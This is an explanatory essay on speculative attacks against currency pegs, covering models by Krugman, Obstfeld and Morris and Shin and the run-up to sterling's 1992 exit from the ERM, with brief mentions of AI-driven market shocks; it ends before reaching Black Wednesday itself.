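# Speculative currency attacks and reflexive markets: designing crisis measures that traders will anticipate, and what this means for AI shocks

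## How a market crisis differs from a natural disaster and from an attack

A speculative attack is large-scale selling of a currency or asset by traders who expect the authorities to stop supporting it. The classic target is a pegged currency, which a government has promised to hold at, or within a band around, a fixed price in another currency. Traders test the promise when they doubt that the government is able or willing to keep it. Such a crisis is hard to prepare for because the people causing the pressure study the officials' plans and trade on what they expect to happen next. An AI shock is a sudden, large disruption caused by AI systems, their use, or a change in the fortunes of the firms that build them. It would present the same problem if investors, companies or users acted early on a guess about the official response.

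### The bet against a peg

To keep a peg, a central bank must use its reserves to buy its own currency whenever too few other people want it at the promised price. The International Monetary Fund defines reserves as external assets that a country's monetary authorities control and can readily use for purposes such as intervening in currency markets and maintaining confidence. Reserves can run out because a central bank can create its own currency but not dollars.

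The trader's usual tool is the short sale, which means selling a borrowed asset in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. In an example from the SEC, the US securities regulator, an investor borrows shares at $60, sells them at once, and buys replacements for the lender when the price has dropped to $40. The investor keeps the difference, less costs.

Betting against a pegged currency can be a one-way bet, meaning that the trader gains much if the authorities give way and loses little if they do not. Suppose a government pegs its currency, the crown, at ten to the dollar. A trader borrows 100 million crowns for a month at a cost of 1% and sells them for $10 million. If the peg breaks and the crown falls to 12.5 to the dollar, the trader can buy the 101 million crowns needed to repay the loan for $8.08 million, making a profit of $1.92 million. If the peg holds, the trader loses $100,000.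 The trade therefore breaks even on average if the chance of a break within the month is about 5%.

What happens next depends on the central bank, which might spend more reserves, raise interest rates to make borrowing crowns more expensive, or abandon the peg. Traders therefore watch the fundamentals, the conditions such as reserves, debt and unemployment that determine how much pressure a peg can bear. They also watch one another, since each sale drains reserves and makes the next trader's bet a little safer. At the extreme, this produces a self-fulfilling crisis, which happens only because enough people expect it.

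### Three kinds of hazard

An earthquake is a passive hazard, unaffected by plans for responding to it, so engineers can publish a building code without making the next earthquake worse. An adversarial hazard comes from someone who wants the harm and plans around the defence, so a published list of guarded buildings helps an attacker find an unguarded one. In a run on a currency peg, the sellers read official plans as closely as an attacker would, but most of them want money and gain nothing from the damage itself. They trade in a reflexive market, where beliefs move prices, prices change the underlying situation, and that change in turn affects beliefs.

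| | Passive hazard (earthquake) | Adversarial hazard (planned attack) | Reflexive market (run on a peg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the actors want? | There are no actors | To cause damage | Profit, or safety for their own money |
| Do they foresee the response? | No | Yes, and they plan around it | Yes, and they trade on their guess |
| Do they coordinate? | No | Often, by secret plan | Mostly without agreement, by watching the same prices and statements |
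| Is harm the aim? | No | Yes | Usually not; it is a by-product |
| What makes them stop? | The physical process ends | Defeat, deterrence, or a search for an easier target | The bet no longer pays, or they have covered their risk |

Defenders can inform, deceive, deter or distract a terrorist, as GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* points out, but not a hurricane. Officials can do all of this to a trader too, although a trader they have deceived once will trust their next announcement less.

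A defender should also allocate money differently when the other side can anticipate the defence. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among sites that face chance events and among sites that face a strategic opponent. The best plan against chance events concentrates the money on the sites where it has the highest impact, while the best plan against an opponent spreads it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

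In a made-up example, a disaster would cost 90 in one town and 80 in another, and the defender has a budget of 40. Each unit of spending cuts the loss by 1 in the first town and by 2 in the second. If a storm is equally likely to hit either town, the defender should spend the whole budget on the second, which cuts the loss there to zero and the average loss to 45. But an attacker who sees this will strike the first town and cause a loss of 90. Against the attacker, the defender should spend 30 on the first town and 10 on the second, which leaves a loss of 60 in either place. Golany and colleagues note that planners commonly divide money in proportion instead, and that this matches neither solution. Here, a split in proportion to the possible losses gives an average loss of about 56 from the storm and a worst loss of about 69 from the attacker, both higher than under the best plan for each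 threat.

Governments nonetheless often prepare for every kind of emergency together. Zhuang and Bier (2007) object that this "all-hazards" approach does not explicitly consider how a terrorist will analyse the defences and respond. Rios and Rios Insua recount that some specialists defend using ordinary risk analysis for terrorism, including event trees, which trace chains of possible events and attach a probability to each branch. Others warn against treating a terrorist's choices like random accidents.

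Speculators, like attackers, look for the weakest point, but the weakness of a currency peg depends partly on how many people expect it to fail. Visible strength can therefore reduce the threat itself, and a hurried defence can increase it.

### Soros's reflexivity and its critics

George Soros has argued for decades that economists neglect this loop. He ran one of the best-known hedge funds (private investment funds that can bet on falling as well as rising prices), which reportedly made more than a billion dollars betting against the pound in 1992 (The New York Review of Books). His *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (2014) starts from two propositions. People who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly, which he calls fallibility, and their imperfect views change the situation through what they do, which he calls reflexivity.

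On this account, thinking has a cognitive function, which is to understand the world, and a manipulative function, which is to change it to one's advantage. The two interfere with each other when they operate at once, because the facts people are trying to learn depend partly on their own decisions. Whether "It is raining" is true doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but saying "I love you" may change how the listener feels, and the listener's response may then change the speaker's feelings. A finance minister's statement that the peg will hold is much closer to "I love you", because it can change what traders do and therefore whether the peg holds.

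The loop often corrects itself, bringing views and reality closer together, but sometimes it drives them apart. Soros's example is bank lending to countries such as Brazil in the 1970s. Lenders judged a country's creditworthiness by ratios such as debt to national income, which they took to be objective. But the lending improved the ratios, which encouraged more lending, until US interest rates rose and the bubble burst in 1982. Soros includes the authorities in the loop because they also act on imperfect understanding. Market reactions usually help them correct their mistakes, but occasionally a mistake is self-validating and starts a vicious or virtuous circle.

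Many economists found little new in Soros's theory of reflexivity. When he first set it out in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), Robert Solow of MIT doubted whether Soros understood simultaneous equations, the elementary tool for describing quantities that determine one another. Guala (2013) makes the objection more carefully in *Reflexivity and equilibria*. Standard rational choice theory can already describe feedback loops, for example with models of multiple equilibria (several possible outcomes, each of which holds if people expect it) or informational cascades (people copying earlier choices instead of using their own information). Guala thinks people sometimes lack the information to identify the equilibria and the tipping points between them.

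Soros grants that his propositions are obvious, "but only up to a point", and says they deserve attention because economists have ignored them. He makes a stronger argument in a 2008 book, quoted in The New York Review of Books, that prices can change the fundamentals. Critics had taken him to mean only that biased views move prices. A company with overpriced shares can use them to buy a rival cheaply, and so produce the earnings growth that investors had wrongly expected. In a currency crisis, officials who raise interest rates to defend a peg can increase unemployment, which makes the original doubts about the peg more accurate.

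Guala's argument about theory is stronger than Soros's. Economists have models of currency attacks in which expectations bring about the outcome, while Soros offers no formal alternative and says that his approach can identify changes in a trend but not their date. But this doesn't help an official much, because on Guala's own account perhaps nobody knows where the tipping point is. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (2013) takes a middle position. It uses theory, market data and laboratory experiments to stress the importance of outcomes in which people's expectations are not fully rational but almost come true. Soros also restricted reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants", and left open whether a computerised stock-trading program is one.

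### The wobble of the Millennium Bridge

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) describes a similar loop in less philosophical terms. It distinguishes between exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside a system, and endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. The paper uses a footbridge as an illustration.

When London's Millennium Bridge opened on 10 June 2000, thousands of people crowded on to it, and within moments it was swaying so violently that some clung to the side-rails. It then stayed closed for more than 18 months. Engineers found that sideways vibration at one cycle per second set off the sway. People take about two steps a second, pushing slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, which makes one full sideways cycle per second. Each push is only about 25 newtons, and in a crowd walking at random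 the pushes should cancel out. If every step were independent, the chance of a thousand people falling into step would be close to zero.

The walkers' steps were not independent, because whenever the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. This pushed the bridge further, so everyone adjusted again. With enough people and a gust of wind, they were almost certain to end up walking in step. In tests, the critical number of walkers was 156. Adding people made little difference up to that point, but ten more increased the wobble sharply.

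Danielsson and Shin expect endogenous risk wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. A roulette player can learn the odds from past spins, since no bet affects the wheel, but in poker the outcome depends on what the other players do. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand later put the idea in mathematical terms in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (2010). If traders who perceive a risk of *r* act in ways that produce an actual risk of *f*(*r*), the market is in equilibrium where *r* = *f*(*r*). Such an equation can have more than one solution, for instance a calm one and a turbulent one, so the market can have multiple equilibria, like those Guala describes.

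The analogy leaves out anticipation, which matters a great deal to an official. The pedestrians reacted to the bridge and did not try to guess what the engineers would do.

Traders try to guess what policymakers will do, which is why past data can mislead the people who set policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that people base their behaviour on the policy they expect, so a pattern observed under one policy can vanish when the policy changes. His best-known example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Surprise inflation can raise output for a while because sellers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own, but if a government adopts permanently higher inflation to exploit this, sellers come to expect it and the gain in output disappears. Lucas also calculated that a tax credit for investment could have about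 seven times as much effect if firms expected it to be brief rather than lasting. Likewise, years of data in which a currency rebounded from the floor of its band show what traders did while they believed that the central bank would buy there, and are a poor guide to what traders will do once they doubt it. Lucas concluded that officials who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

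### Predators, and sellers who only protect themselves

The middle category has untidy edges. Some traders come close to being adversaries, because another trader's ruin is how they make their money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, model a market in which the price is

*p* = *μ* − *λ*(*S* − *X*)

Here *μ* is the asset's expected final value, *S* is the total supply and *X* is the amount that large traders hold. Long-term investors hold the rest, and *λ* measures how far the price must fall for them to take one more unit. When a large trader has to sell, *X* falls and so does the price. Rivals who know about the sale sell at the same time, lower the price further, and then buy back at a profit. Their selling can even ruin a trader who would otherwise have survived. The tactic is profitable when the market is illiquid and the victim's position is large relative to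 what the rivals can buy, and it is most intense when there are few such rivals.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's real-world evidence is largely anecdotal. For instance, they cite a magazine's allegation that Goldman Sachs and other firms sold ahead of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. They also stress that the same large traders stabilise prices most of the time, so an official cannot simply draw up a list of predators in advance.

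Other sellers are only trying to limit their losses. Even short sellers may be hedging, or offsetting a risk on something they own, as the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* explains. Much of the selling in the stock market crash of October 1987 came from portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling by formula as prices fell. Danielsson and Shin report estimates that formal programs of this kind covered about $100 billion, or some 3% of the market's value before the crash. The market fell by around 10% from the Wednesday to the Friday before the crash. The formulas required about $12 billion of sales over those days, but investors had made only about $4 billion of them. Much of the selling was therefore still to come when trading opened on Monday 19 October, and investors who wanted protection from a crash helped to cause it. The official inquiry, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote,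 found that more aggressive institutions had meanwhile sold because they expected further declines.

Traders' roles can also change quickly. During the Asian financial crisis, hedge funds profited as local borrowers with dollar debts rushed to cover themselves. By October 1998, a year later, many funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and they rushed to sell them as the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days.

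To an official, a currency sale looks much the same whatever the seller's motive. A speculator stops selling when the bet is no longer profitable, but a company that needs dollars to cover a debt will keep selling its own currency until the debt is covered. A measure that punishes all sellers will hurt that company too, so managers who expect the measure have a good reason to sell sooner.

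## Working out what is driving the pressure

Before choosing a response, an official has to work out why people are selling, because the right response depends on the cause. The government may be following a policy that will eventually use up its reserves. Traders may be selling mainly because they expect others to sell. Or one large trader may be able to start a run that smaller ones could not. A foreign loan can end a panic, for example, but if a budget deficit is draining the reserves, the loan only postpones the collapse.

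### A policy that cannot last

In the oldest of the modern models, the pressure comes from government overspending. Krugman's *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) describes a "standard" crisis in which reserves decline gradually until a sudden attack exhausts them, generally well before the gradual decline would have. Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a cleaner version in 1984.

In this model the government spends more than it raises in taxes, and the central bank covers the difference by creating money. While the peg holds, people want to keep only a certain amount of the currency. They exchange the surplus for dollars at the central bank, so reserves fall as fast as the bank creates new credit.

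Traders who foresee this will not wait until the dollar reserves run out. If they did, the currency would drop suddenly on a date everyone knew, and anyone who had bought dollars a moment earlier would make an instant profit. Each trader therefore tries to buy slightly before the others, which brings the attack forward.

The timing of the attack depends on the shadow exchange rate, which is the rate that would prevail if the peg had already collapsed and the central bank had no reserves left. At first the shadow rate is stronger than the peg, so traders who bought up all the reserves would lose money when the currency rose. Steady money creation weakens the shadow rate until it equals the peg. Traders attack at that point because an earlier attack would lose money and a later one would leave a foreseeable profit for somebody else to take first.

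Danielsson (2013), in *Currency Crisis Models*, gives the timing in logarithms, where small differences are roughly percentages. With foreign prices and interest rates normalised to zero, the shadow rate at time *t* is

log *ẽ* = *αμ* + *d*₀ + *μt*

Here *ẽ* is the price of foreign currency, *d*₀ is the initial level of domestic credit, *μ* is its growth rate, and *α* measures how much less money people want to hold when interest rates rise. Setting the shadow rate equal to the peg *ē* gives the time of the attack:

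*T* = (log *ē* − *d*₀ − *αμ*) / *μ*

At the start, log *ē* − *d*₀ is the stock of reserves, *r*₀, so the formula simplifies to *T* = *r*₀/*μ* − *α*. Drakos derives the same result in *Speculative Attacks*. The first term is the date on which reserves would run out if nobody attacked, and *α* is how much sooner the attack comes.

Suppose that reserves start at 0.4, credit grows by 0.1 a year and *α* is 1. Without an attack, reserves would last until the end of year four. Instead, traders attack at the end of year three and buy the remaining 0.1, a quarter of the original stock, all at once. They buy this amount because, once the peg ends, people expect the currency to lose 10% a year and so want to hold 0.1 less of it. If traders had attacked a year earlier, the currency would have risen by about 10%, while if they had all waited until the end of year four, it would have fallen by about 10%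 overnight.

Feenstra and Taylor note that faster credit growth brings the collapse forward and increases the loss of reserves. If credit grows by 0.2 a year in the example, the attack comes after one year and takes half of the original reserves. A foreign loan of 0.2 delays the attack from year three to year five and changes nothing else. The remedy is to stop creating money to pay for the deficit, or to give up the peg while there are still reserves left. A loan helps only if the government uses the extra time to do one of these.

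Danielsson's example is Argentina, which fixed the peso at one to the dollar in 1991. Strong growth hid persistent budget deficits, and debt rose relative to national income even in the good years. In late 2000 the government could not repay its maturing debt, and the IMF committed $14 billion as part of a $40 billion package. The government raised taxes, cut spending and, in July 2001, passed a zero-deficit law, but these measures deepened the recession. The government defaulted in December and abandoned the peg in January 2002. By the end of that year a dollar cost about 3.4 pesos. The budget was the right thing to worry about, but by 2001 correcting it was so painful that doing so was itself a reason to leave the peg.

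The simple model doesn't account for the size of that fall, because in it the currency doesn't jump at all on the day of the attack. In Broner's (2007) explanation, the attack can come after the shadow rate reaches the peg if some people lack full information about the fundamentals, and by then the currency is overvalued. An official who has calculated *T* from confidential figures should therefore be little reassured if *T* passes without an attack.

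### Fear that justifies itself

In Krugman's 1979 model, the peg is certain to fail, and speculators determine only when. Maurice Obstfeld's *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1986) found that even a "permanently viable" peg may collapse if people think it might. His best-known illustration, from *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995), is a game with two traders.

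Each trader holds 6 units of the local currency and can keep them or pay 1 to sell them to the central bank for foreign reserves. If the traders exhaust the reserves, the price of foreign currency rises by 50%, so each unit of reserves they bought earns them half a unit. Obstfeld considers a central bank with reserves of 20, 10 or 6.

| Reserves | If one trader sells | If both sell | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
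| 20 | The peg holds and the seller loses 1 | The peg holds and each loses 1 | The peg survives |
| 10 | The peg holds and the seller loses 1 | The peg breaks; each gets 5 units and gains 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | Either |
| 6 | The peg breaks; the seller gets 6 units and gains 3 − 1 = 2 | The peg breaks; each gets 3 units and gains 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | The peg breaks |

With reserves of 20, the traders cannot win even if they sell all 12 of their units, so neither sells. With reserves of 6, each trader does better by selling whatever the other does. The best choice depends on the other trader only when reserves are 10. Each trader should then do what they expect the other to do, whether that is holding or selling, so either expectation comes true if both traders share it.

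If the central bank has reserves of 10 and visibly borrows another 3, the two traders can no longer exhaust them, so neither has a reason to sell and the bank never has to spend the loan. In the overspending model, by contrast, an outside lender would have to keep lending for as long as the deficit lasted.

Governments rarely fight to the last dollar, however. They usually give up a peg because defending it has become too painful. Danielsson sets out a model of this choice by the economist Laurence Copeland. Let *g* be the gap between the exchange rate that the government would like and the peg, and let *x* be the fall in the currency that traders expect. The government keeps the peg if

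(*ψg* + *ηx*)² < *Q*

where *Q* is the political and reputational cost of devaluing. The first term is the harm from an overvalued currency, such as unemployment. The second is the harm from the high interest rates that a government must offer when traders expect a devaluation. If they expect none, *x* is zero, and if they expect the government to give way, *x* equals *g*.

If *ψ* = *η* = 1 and *Q* = 225, the government keeps the peg at a gap of 5 even if everyone expects it to fall, since 10² is less than 225. At a gap of 16, it abandons the peg even if nobody expects it to, since 16² is more than 225. For gaps between 7.5 and 15, the outcome depends on what traders believe. Reserves don't appear in this calculation, so an official who watches only reserves could miss the danger.

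Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, objected that this range of uncertain outcomes is narrower than it looks, because fundamentals seldom stand still. If everyone knows that the gap is growing and will eventually pass 15, traders will expect a devaluation just before it does. That expectation makes the peg not worth keeping at that point, so traders will expect the devaluation a little earlier still. The same reasoning applies to each earlier date, back to when the gap reaches 7.5, the first point at which an attack can succeed. If the gap is instead as likely to grow as to shrink in the near future, the uncertain range in the example is from 7.5 to 10.

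When Krugman presented the paper at a conference, its discussant, Timothy Kehoe, replied that the result holds if expecting a devaluation tomorrow hurts the government today. In Obstfeld's model, the harm comes from what people expect the government to do today, so a known collapse tomorrow makes no difference. If both kinds of expectation do harm, the uncertain range shrinks but doesn't disappear. By 1999, Krugman had conceded in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right". The argument about deteriorating fundamentals is still useful because it suggests that an official who finds a peg in the uncertain range should ask whether the fundamentals are getting better or worse.

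### How private information produces a single threshold

If either outcome is possible, an official cannot tell when an attack will come or whether a particular measure will prevent it. Morris and Shin (1998) point out in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* that several European currencies had been "ripe" for attack for at least two years before the crises of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. A theory in which beliefs simply switch cannot explain why the attacks came when they did.

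Morris and Shin traced the problem to the assumption in Obstfeld's game that the state of the reserves is common knowledge, meaning that all the traders know it, know that the others know it, and so on without end. Real traders each have a slightly different view. If a peg is doomed when an index of fundamentals is below 20, and each trader's estimate of the index can be wrong by up to 1, a trader needs an estimate above 21 to be sure that the peg is not doomed. Another trader's estimate may be 2 lower, so it takes an estimate above 23 to be sure that everyone else is sure, and above 25 to be sure that everyone is sure of that. Each further level requires a higher estimate, so however healthy the index is, traders cannot be sure at every level. They may all know that a currency is sound and still sell it because they are unsure what other traders believe about each other.

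This uncertainty leaves only one possible outcome. The simplest version of the argument resembles the example of lenders to a troubled project in Morris and Shin (2001), *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*. Let *θ* be the resilience of a peg or a bank, measured as the share of holders who can leave before it fails. Anyone who leaves gets zero. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if no crisis comes. If everyone knew *θ* exactly, a run could either happen or not happen at any value between 0 and 1.

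Now let each holder see *θ* with a small private error, with no public information to suggest which values are likely, and suppose that people leave if their estimate is below some cut-off. Consider the holder whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. This person has no idea whether most other people's estimates are higher or lower, and so should treat every possible share of leavers, from none to all, as equally likely. The peg survives if that share is no greater than its resilience. At the critical level of resilience, *θ**, the chance of this is simply *θ**. Staying is therefore worth *bθ** − *c* on average. This must equal zero, since someone at the cut-off is by definition indifferent between staying and leaving, and so

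*θ** = *c*/*b*

This is the run threshold, the level of resilience below which enough people sell or withdraw to bring the system down. If *c* = 1 and *b* = 4, the threshold is 0.25, so a peg that can survive the departure of 30% of holders will stand. A peg that can survive only 20% leaving will fall, even though it would survive if everybody stayed.

No other pattern of behaviour is stable. People whose estimates show that the peg is doomed will sell whatever the others do. Those with slightly more favourable estimates know this, so they sell too, which gives those just above them a reason to sell. The same reasoning works downwards from people who are sure that the peg is safe, and the two lines of reasoning meet at the cut-off. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, show that the result holds for a broad class of probability distributions. It also holds when everyone observes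 an irrelevant event, such as a sunspot, that might have served as a signal to sell.

With a single threshold, an official can work out what each measure would do. Raising the reward for staying from 4 to 5 lowers the threshold to 0.2. A charge of 0.5 on leaving lowers it to 0.125, because the holder at the cut-off now compares staying with a loss of 0.5. This assumes that people cannot leave before the charge applies. Extra reserves instead raise *θ* itself. Morris and Shin warn against valuing reserves only by the occasions when the central bank would spend them. If everyone can see the reserves, each trader expects the others to be less aggressive, and some attacks never begin.

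One of their policy conclusions needs correcting. They inferred from their 1998 model that direct capital controls would do little when traders' information is very precise, because the amount of "hot money", which can move quickly between countries, would then have no effect on the threshold. But the formula behind this result gives the trader at the cut-off an even chance of success, however many others must sell. Heinemann and Illing report that the formula was faulty and that the likelihood of an attack does depend on the critical mass of sellers. Officials therefore have reason to care how much money could leave, even when traders are well informed.

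### When everyone watches the same number

The argument for a single threshold depends on the holder at the cut-off being unsure what others think. A precise public statistic removes much of that doubt, because it tells people roughly what everyone else's estimates must be. In their 2001 paper, Morris and Shin worked out how much public information is too much in a model of a bank run. Let *p* be the precision of public information (one divided by the variance of its error) and *q* the precision of each person's private information. There is a single outcome if

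*p*²(*p* + *q*) / [*q*(*p* + 2*q*)] ≤ 2*π*

In this model, the bank is vulnerable to a self-fulfilling run when the return on its investments lies between 0 and 1. If the public forecast of that return has a typical error of 0.1, a single outcome is guaranteed only when private estimates have a typical error of about 0.034 or less. If the public error falls to 0.05, the private error must be below about 0.009. Halving the public error therefore means private estimates must be nearly four times as accurate. A forecast from an AI model that most traders consult could have the same effect as an official statistic.

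Even where the outcome is unique, public news has an exaggerated effect. A bad figure that everyone sees makes each lender more pessimistic about both the borrower and the other lenders. In Morris and Shin's example of the troubled project, public news therefore shifts the point at which lenders abandon it. Close to that point, the probability of collapse rises about 1.66 times as fast as it would if the point were fixed.

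This complicates the advice to be transparent. In 1998 Morris and Shin recommended prominent public announcements to restore common knowledge that the fundamentals were sound. They thought the $40 billion rescue package the Clinton administration announced for Mexico worked more through its publicity than its size. Their advice makes sense if an announcement convinces people that the country is safe whatever others do. But if it reveals precisely that the country is in the vulnerable range, it may help sellers to coordinate. Heinemann and Illing also favour transparency, but by that they mean policy that lets each trader form a more accurate private estimate. In their example, this makes attacks less likely. An announcement may also cause trouble by signalling what the government itself fears.

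Laboratory evidence suggests that public information poses a real but modest danger. In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels put people in groups of 15 and asked them to choose repeatedly between a safe payment of 20 or 50 and a risky one. The risky choice stood for joining an attack and paid out only if enough others made it too. A number drawn at random between 10 and 90 set the prize, and the higher it was, the fewer people had to join for the attack to succeed. Everyone saw the number in some sessions, while in others each person saw a private estimate that could be wrong by up to 10.

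The groups that saw the true number were about as predictable as those with private information, though they should have been harder to predict if public information made the outcome arbitrary. People generally used thresholds in both kinds of session, and the differences between the two were small. Those with private information came closer to the threshold that the theory predicts, while those with public information attacked somewhat more readily, closer to what would have been best for the attackers as a group. Changing the payments moved behaviour in the direction the theory implies. The experiment supports using the threshold to judge whether a measure will help more than it supports using it to calculate exactly where a run will start. Unlike currency traders, its participants also knew the precise rewards and how many other attackers they needed.

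### One trader who is large enough

A large trader matters most where small ones would have trouble coordinating. Suppose a single fund holds all 12 units of currency in Obstfeld's game. With reserves of 10, it no longer has to guess what anyone else will do. It can buy all the reserves, gain 5, pay costs of 2 and keep 3. The peg, which might have survived with two traders, is now certain to fall. With reserves of 20, however, the fund cannot break the peg, because its 12 units are still too few to exhaust the reserves.

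Few real speculators are that large relative to a central bank. In his 1996 paper, Krugman considered whether someone like George Soros could break a peg through the direct effect of his sales, which would push up domestic interest rates. He doubted it, since most estimates suggested this would take more money than even Soros had, and governments could intervene on a larger scale. He thought the effect on other traders could be much more powerful. If a speculator with a reputation for breaking pegs starts to sell, others may follow just because they expect other people to react, even if they don't think he knows anything they don't.

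*Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Giancarlo Corsetti, Amil Dasgupta, Morris and Shin, 2004) models one large investor and many small ones, each deciding whether to attack on the basis of private information. The large investor's presence leads the small ones to attack currencies with stronger fundamentals than they otherwise would, even if they cannot see what the large investor does. The effect may be small or zero, depending on how well informed the large investor is compared with the others. It is much stronger if the large investor can trade first and the small ones can watch.

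An official who suspects a large trader therefore needs to find out how large and how visible the trader's position is. Measures that make the bet more expensive or harder to advertise could help. But the trader is dangerous only because the peg is already in the range where an attack can succeed, and another trader may take the same opportunity later. Krugman added that small traders who expect a large one to attack may sell first, in which case the large one never has to act. He left open how the large trader would make money if everyone saw the attack coming.

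### Telling the causes apart

Officials can start by asking what would happen if the selling stopped tomorrow. If reserves would still run out, or the government would still want to leave the peg, the underlying problem is policy. If the peg could last indefinitely, fear is the better diagnosis, and officials can then ask whether the fear would fade without the largest seller. Nobody can observe the answers directly, so officials have to rely on signs.

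| Diagnosis | Signs that point to it | Why they can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable policy | Central bank credit grows while reserves fall; debt or overvaluation rises steadily | A government may give up for political reasons while its reserves and budget look healthy |
| Self-fulfilling fear | A sudden attack without matching bad news; strong reactions to widely watched figures | A slow decline can also end in a sudden attack |
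| One large trader | A concentrated short position that others know about and copy | Small traders may sell first because they expect a large one to |

Europe's crises of 1992–1993 show how hard it can be to tell what is driving pressure on a currency. Traders attacked several currencies in the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), which kept European currencies within bands around fixed rates. Barry Eichengreen, Andrew Rose and Charles Wyplosz compared these attacks with many others, and Krugman's 1996 paper summarises their findings. Large deficits and rapid credit growth preceded many currency crises, but not those in the ERM. Governments did not noticeably loosen policy in the two years after the ERM attacks, though they might have done so if traders had correctly foreseen a change of course. Investors did not demand higher interest rates on the threatened currencies until shortly before the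 attacks.

Krugman showed that each of these signs can be explained without self-fulfilling fear, though Obstfeld read the lack of warning as evidence of it. The fundamentals that mattered may have been unemployment and public patience, which a study of budgets and credit would miss. A gradual decline in fundamentals can cause an abrupt crisis when it reaches a critical level, even on a day without dramatic news. The traders' calm is a puzzle for both theories, because traders who knew that a currency was vulnerable to a panic should have demanded higher interest rates for that risk too. It is especially puzzling because several economists had predicted that the ERM would break up. Krugman suspected that markets had been short-sighted.

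Some of the figures that made the franc look strong were symptoms of the pressure on it. France had lower inflation than Germany, a smaller budget deficit and a healthier trade position, and some commentators concluded that the attack on the franc was irrational. But Germany was borrowing heavily to pay for reunification, and its central bank raised interest rates to prevent inflation. France had to match those rates to keep its peg. This pushed it into recession, which reduced inflation and imports.

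A link between weak fundamentals and crises also doesn't show whether people's fear of each other is driving the pressure. The economist Gary Gorton found that American bank panics between 1863 and 1914 tended to come when measures of risk crossed a threshold, which seems to rule out panics driven by mood. Morris and Shin replied that their theory implies the same pattern, because people fear one another's fear most when conditions are bad. They suggest testing whether people respond more to public information than to equally relevant private information. If so, people are probably worrying about what others will do.

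Failed attacks are just as ambiguous. Sweden defeated an attack on the krona in September 1992 with very high interest rates, but had to let the currency float on 19 November when traders tried again. Krugman treats the first attack as a "probing" one, in which traders did not know how much pain the government would accept and it was rational for them to sell until they found out. When the government proved more determined than they had thought, the pressure faded until conditions got worse. Argentina held its peg through the Latin American crisis of 1994–1995, despite a banking crisis and unemployment above 20%. This was good evidence that the government was determined, but not that the budget would support the peg for another decade.

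## Deciding whether to defend: sterling in 1992

Once officials have a view of why people are selling, they must decide how much the peg is worth to them, while traders look for signs of what officials will do. The British government faced this choice on 16 September 1992 (Black Wednesday). That day it spent about $22 billion of foreign currency, announced two interest rate increases and then abandoned its peg. Naef (2022), in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, reconstructs the day from the Bank of England's archives, which include its currency dealers' daily reports and a note that William Allen, who ran the operations, wrote from memory four days later.

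### A floor with two guarantors

Britain joined the ERM on 8 October 1990, mainly to bring down inflation. Most members had to keep their currencies within 2.25% of an agreed rate against each of the others, and Britain within 6%. The German mark was the strongest currency, so the limit that mattered for the pound was its floor of 2.778 marks. *Using option prices to estimate realignment probabilities in the European Monetary System* (Malz, 1996) explains that the Bank of England and the Bundesbank both had to buy unlimited amounts of pounds at that price.

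The German half of this promise had an exception. When the system began, German officials feared that supporting weak currencies would cause inflation at home. *Imported or Home Grown?* (Eichengreen and Naef, 2020) describes an exchange of letters that allowed the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop buying those currencies if it thought other countries had failed to adjust their policies. The pound's floor therefore depended on the Bundesbank's willingness to buy pounds as well as on British reserves.

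Traders could also doubt how much hardship Britain itself would tolerate. The country was in recession, but the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992) explains that ERM membership left little room to cut interest rates below Germany's. Most British mortgages had floating rates, so a rate increase would quickly hurt homeowners, whose support the Conservative government needed. Ministers would also take the blame for any increase because the Bank of England was not yet independent.

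In June, Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, the plan for a single European currency, and France was due to vote on it on 20 September. A French "no" would have removed one of the main reasons for European governments to tolerate high interest rates. On 3 September Britain announced that it would borrow foreign currency worth about £7.25 billion to buy pounds. The Independent called this an astute move that had surprised the markets, but it relieved the pressure on sterling only briefly.

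### How traders came to doubt German support

At a meeting of European finance ministers in Bath on 4–5 September, the British chancellor, Norman Lamont, pressed the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, to cut interest rates. Schlesinger conceded only that there was no immediate need to raise them. Lamont told reporters that this was a firm promise. Three days later, when other central bank governors wanted to reaffirm the Bath commitments, Schlesinger objected that the Bundesbank had never been a party to them. He also met Soros, who left the meeting convinced that the lira and the pound would soon fall.

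The lira fell first. Germany had spent more than $4 billion supporting it on 3–4 September, but on Saturday 12 September the Bundesbank invoked its exception and told Italy that it would stop. On Sunday, ministers announced a 7% devaluation of the lira, which Britain refused to join. In return for the devaluation, the Bundesbank cut one of its main interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point and the other by half a point. Traders thought these cuts were too small, and they had now seen "unlimited" support end over a weekend.

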